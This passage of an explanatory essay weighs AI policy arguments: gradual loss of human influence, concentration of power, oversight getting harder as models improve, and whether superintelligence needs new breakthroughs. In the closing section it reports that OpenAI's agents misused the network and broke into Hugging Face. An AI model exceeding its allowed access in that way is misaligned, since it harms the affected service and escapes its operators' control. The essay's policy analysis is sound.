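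If people lose influence gradually, small steps don't make mistakes easier to correct, because no single step looks like a failure. Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes that AI will eventually replace most human work, which employment figures don't yet show. People could also use the power they have now to protect their future influence, for instance by giving everyone a share in AI companies. The argument is a good reason to do this early, but it doesn't show that societies will fail to.

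Concentrated power is a more immediate worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects rapid progress, but his concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on it. CBS News quotes him as writing that if companies did manage to control superintelligence, the result would be "the most intense concentration of power in human history". The risk of misuse doesn't depend on rapid progress either, since a terrorist needs only a system that can and will help build a weapon.

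Both concerns make AI policy urgent, but they don't necessarily make alignment urgent. A dictator would gain more power from a system that obeyed him perfectly than from an unreliable one. Solving alignment only in the sense of obedience could therefore concentrate power further, unless laws or other institutions limited what the system's owner could do.

Oversight can also get harder as AI gradually improves. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If this continues, the chance of correcting a flaw will fall with each new system, and a good record with earlier systems will be less reassuring.

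### Expecting a new kind of system without feeling any hurry

LeCun expects a new design but thinks there will be years to make it safe. Others think the necessary breakthroughs are too uncertain to plan for. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote that many computer scientists thought AI would need fundamentally new methods to come closer to true understanding, and that these methods might never arrive. He therefore saw no reason to hurry over superintelligence, but he considered the harms from existing AI urgent.

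In the illustration, O'Shaughnessy's position resembles the column with 15 years left, where waiting has no downside. Some experts still think human-level AI is a long way off. In September 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told CBS News that current systems were "nowhere near" general human ability, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought AI would take years, if not decades, to match people comprehensively.

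O'Shaughnessy took OpenAI's delay in training its next model as a sign that progress would slow without new breakthroughs, but progress sped up the following year, partly because of reasoning models. This weakens part of his evidence but doesn't refute his broader point, because faster progress with current methods doesn't prove that they lead to superintelligence.

But if superintelligence requires a breakthrough, it could still arrive soon. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Examples like this are easy to pick in hindsight, and many expected breakthroughs have never come. Still, someone who can't predict when a breakthrough will happen shouldn't be confident that it is 15 years away.

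### Whether planning for superintelligence distorts policy

O'Shaughnessy's main objections were that focusing on superintelligence could take attention away from current harms, justify expensive measures with speculative benefits, and move decisions to security bodies that exclude civil society and less powerful countries. He pointed out that the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they largely left out the harms from products companies were already selling. He also argued that requiring a licence before training advanced AI would make it harder for small companies and open-source developers to compete.

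His concern about security bodies looks well founded. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national security is the best framework for AI policy, and their strategy includes threats to sabotage data centres. A government that adopted this strategy would probably give generals much more influence than labour unions or privacy groups.

Many precautions against superintelligence also address present problems. Outside evaluators could have discovered that OpenAI's agents were misusing the network before they broke into Hugging Face, and better security would protect customers even if AI never reached human level. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting because they want society to learn from ordinary failures, while Chan and colleagues want companies to report on automated research in case it leads to an intelligence explosion. A government could require both kinds of reporting without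 deciding who is right.

This reply doesn't justify a ban, a licence for every large training run or an attack on a foreign data centre. Those measures would do serious harm for little benefit if superintelligence turned out to be impossible or a century away, so their supporters have to argue that the danger is likely and close enough to justify them. Waiting for proof could also be a mistake, since the clearest proof that a large step is possible would come only when it happened.
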